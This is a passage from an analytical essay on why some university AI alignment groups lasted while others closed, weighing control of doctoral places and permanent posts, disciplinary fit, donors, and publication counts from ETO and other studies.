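| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford philosophy | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Closed |
| Global Priorities Institute, Oxford philosophy | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Closed |
| Lazar's lab, Australian philosophy | Yes | Yes | Yes, under one professor | No | Partly | Moved to a school of government |
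| Russell's center, Berkeley computer science | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Active |
| Steinhardt's group, Berkeley | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Active |
| NYU Alignment Research Group | On leave | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Active |
| Oxford computer science and engineering | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Active |
| Krueger's group, Cambridge engineering | No | Yes | Yes, under one professor | Partly | Partly | Leader left |
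| Bengio's group, Montreal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Active, with its largest project outside |
| Tegmark's group, MIT physics | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Active |
| Cambridge's two centres | Yes | Partly | Only recently | Partly | Partly | Active, with little alignment research |

A senior insider helps research last but does not guarantee it. The Global Priorities Institute closed even though its first director, Hilary Greaves, was one. A permanent post makes a professor hard to remove, but the professor can still leave, as Lazar did. Research can also survive the loss of its senior figure, as it did in NYU's group.

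Tegmark's case is the best evidence that having an insider matters. His group's interpretability papers mostly appear at machine learning conferences, so fit with physics journals cannot explain why MIT's physics department hosts the group. But his is the only such group in the table, and MIT has no obligation to replace him with another physicist who studies AI.

The Global Priorities Institute closed despite its good disciplinary fit. Fit seems to help indirectly, by making it easier to win a permanent post. An assistant professor who publishes at the main machine learning conferences can work on alignment and still meet a computer science department's usual standards for promotion. Promotion is harder for a philosopher whose best idea is a forecast about AI.

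Control over doctoral places and permanent posts is the factor that best matches which groups lasted. All the groups that lasted as alignment groups had this control, and neither Oxford philosophy institute did. The number of professors also matters. Krueger and Lazar could supervise doctoral students, but each of their groups depended on one professor. NYU had two other professors when Bowman left, and Berkeley has several.

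### Counts of published research

The broadest recent figures on AI safety research come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University. ETO's Research Almanac counts English-language articles published from 2019 to 2024 and credits each article to every organisation with an author on it. These are the ten organisations with the most articles:

| Organisation | Safety articles | Citations per article |
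|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 90.3 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 56.5 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 50.9 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 | 73.5 |
| Stanford University | 445 | 71.1 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 | 84.4 |
| Google | 363 | 199.5 |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | 358 | 53.0 |
| Technical University of Munich | 340 | 27.5 |
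| Microsoft | 326 | 99.7 |

Carnegie Mellon and Tsinghua lead the universities, although neither hosted any of the five book authors' groups. Oxford and Cambridge are not in the top ten. Oxford was in the top ten for highly cited articles in an earlier edition, which ran to 2023, according to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. It is not in the latest top ten for highly cited articles, but the two editions cover different years.

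These totals favour large universities with many computer scientists, because ETO does not adjust them for size. They also depend on a very broad definition of AI safety. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes any research focused on making AI systems do their intended jobs with few harmful side effects in real use, so papers on bias or on image recognition in bad weather can count even if the researchers are not concerned about superintelligence.

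The same definition usually excludes research agendas and philosophical arguments about what fairness or ethics requires. In ETO's example, a paper arguing that utilitarianism is the best moral theory for AI probably would not count, though one on how to make a system follow utilitarian values probably would. Policy research is also less likely to qualify, so Dafoe's research agenda for AI governance is probably missing, and the count understates what philosophers and political scientists contributed. ETO sorts the articles with a trained program and describes its figures as estimates.

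Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared generative AI research from six American universities, including Berkeley, MIT and NYU, with research from five companies. They found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, of which the universities produced 795, or about two-thirds.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more influence than any of the six universities, at least as measured by citations for this work. The true gap is probably larger, because the data left out the main InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations. A shortage of computing power evidently did not stop universities from publishing, but it may have kept them from running the experiments other researchers most wanted to use.

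AI companies can also weaken a nearby university group by hiring its professors, as when Bowman moved to Anthropic. The table cannot show whether the benefits of being near these companies outweigh this loss, because nearly every group with a lot of computing power is also a computer science group.

### How much donors explain

Open Philanthropy was the main donor to Bostrom's institute, Russell's center and the Global Priorities Institute. Two have closed and one is still active, so the donor alone cannot explain the difference.

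Donors mattered more when the field was small. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, counted safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences. Five of the nine papers from 2019 (56%) had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that the researchers could check (16%).

Open Philanthropy was still the most visible private funder, credited in 120 papers over the whole period, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund with ten. The researchers used a language model to classify papers by title and abstract, and they estimate that they missed about 10% of links to organisations, which is too few to explain the fall. Donors probably helped to start much of the early research, but most new authors at these conferences seem to work without their funding.

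### What philosophy contributed

Philosophers asked what a superintelligence might do long before engineers had a system they could use to test the question. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked outside universities. Bostrom told Asterisk that when he chose his first researchers, he looked for people willing to work where "there is not yet a very clear methodology". In 2006 a computer science department would probably have struggled to judge such candidates because they had no experiments to show.

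Staff at Bostrom's institute had no teaching duties, which gave them time to think. But the institute came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers, so much of its work contributed little to philosophy, its host faculty's discipline.

Philosophy's influence on governance is easier to see outside the faculty, in the independent Centre for the Governance of AI and in government posts like Leung's. Philosophers such as Thorstad, Gallow and Tarsney also improved the original arguments by showing where those arguments needed stronger assumptions. Philosophical work also costs little, because one professor with a permanent post can do it without a laboratory. It may therefore be more secure among scattered philosophers than in a large institute that needs constant grants and appointments.

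### What computer science contributed

Computer scientists turned broad worries into problems that a doctoral student could finish. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Steinhardt and four colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set out five:

- avoiding harmful side effects, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it is in the way
- preventing a system from earning its reward by cheating
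- supervising a system when people can check only some of its work
- letting a system explore without doing anything disastrous
- keeping it reliable in situations that differ from its training

Roytburg and Miller connect several of these problems to earlier philosophical arguments. Bostrom's paperclip maker is an extreme case of harmful side effects, and the supervision problem becomes harder if the system is superintelligent. A student can study either problem in a small simulated world and report a result without first settling how likely a catastrophe is.

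At Berkeley, this approach produced theorems about off switches, experiments in Minecraft and a steady supply of doctorates. Computer science departments could keep hiring and promoting alignment researchers because their results looked like other computer science research.

But computer scientists took up some questions much more than others. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count, 657 were on interpretability and 457 on training systems to behave as intended. Only 26 were on policy and governance, and eight on strategy and forecasting. If Oxford had moved Bostrom's institute to computer science in 2018, its technical researchers might have done well, but Ord and Sandberg would still have needed a place elsewhere.

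### Interdisciplinary hosts

An interdisciplinary centre can give such people a place to work, as the Cambridge centres have done, but its members still tend to publish with others in their own field. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from 12 conferences and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. Just 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields.

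The 83% figure overstates how separate the two fields are, because about half of the authors with more than one paper had used terms from both. The small number of connecting papers is more worrying for an interdisciplinary centre. If one or two people provide most of the links between its disciplines, their departure could leave it with groups that do little research together.

### Which explanations survive

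The best-supported explanation is that alignment research lasted where the people doing it controlled doctoral places and permanent posts, particularly where several professors shared that control. Fit with the discipline probably matters because it helps people get those posts. A senior insider can start a group in almost any department, but may take it along to the next job. Donors can pay for the early years, though their money did not make either Oxford philosophy institute permanent.

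These cases cannot show how much each factor matters separately, because in computer science the people who control permanent posts also tend to have suitable journals and conferences, more computing power and better contacts with companies. It would help to compare departments that differ in only one factor, such as two equally well-equipped computer science departments where only one had hired several alignment professors. The table also leaves out small groups that ended before anyone wrote about them.

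Russell's eventual retirement will be a better test. If permanent posts and doctoral students matter most, alignment research at Berkeley should continue under Dragan, Steinhardt and their colleagues, even if the center shrinks. If the research has depended on Russell's personal standing, students who want to work on alignment may start going elsewhere.
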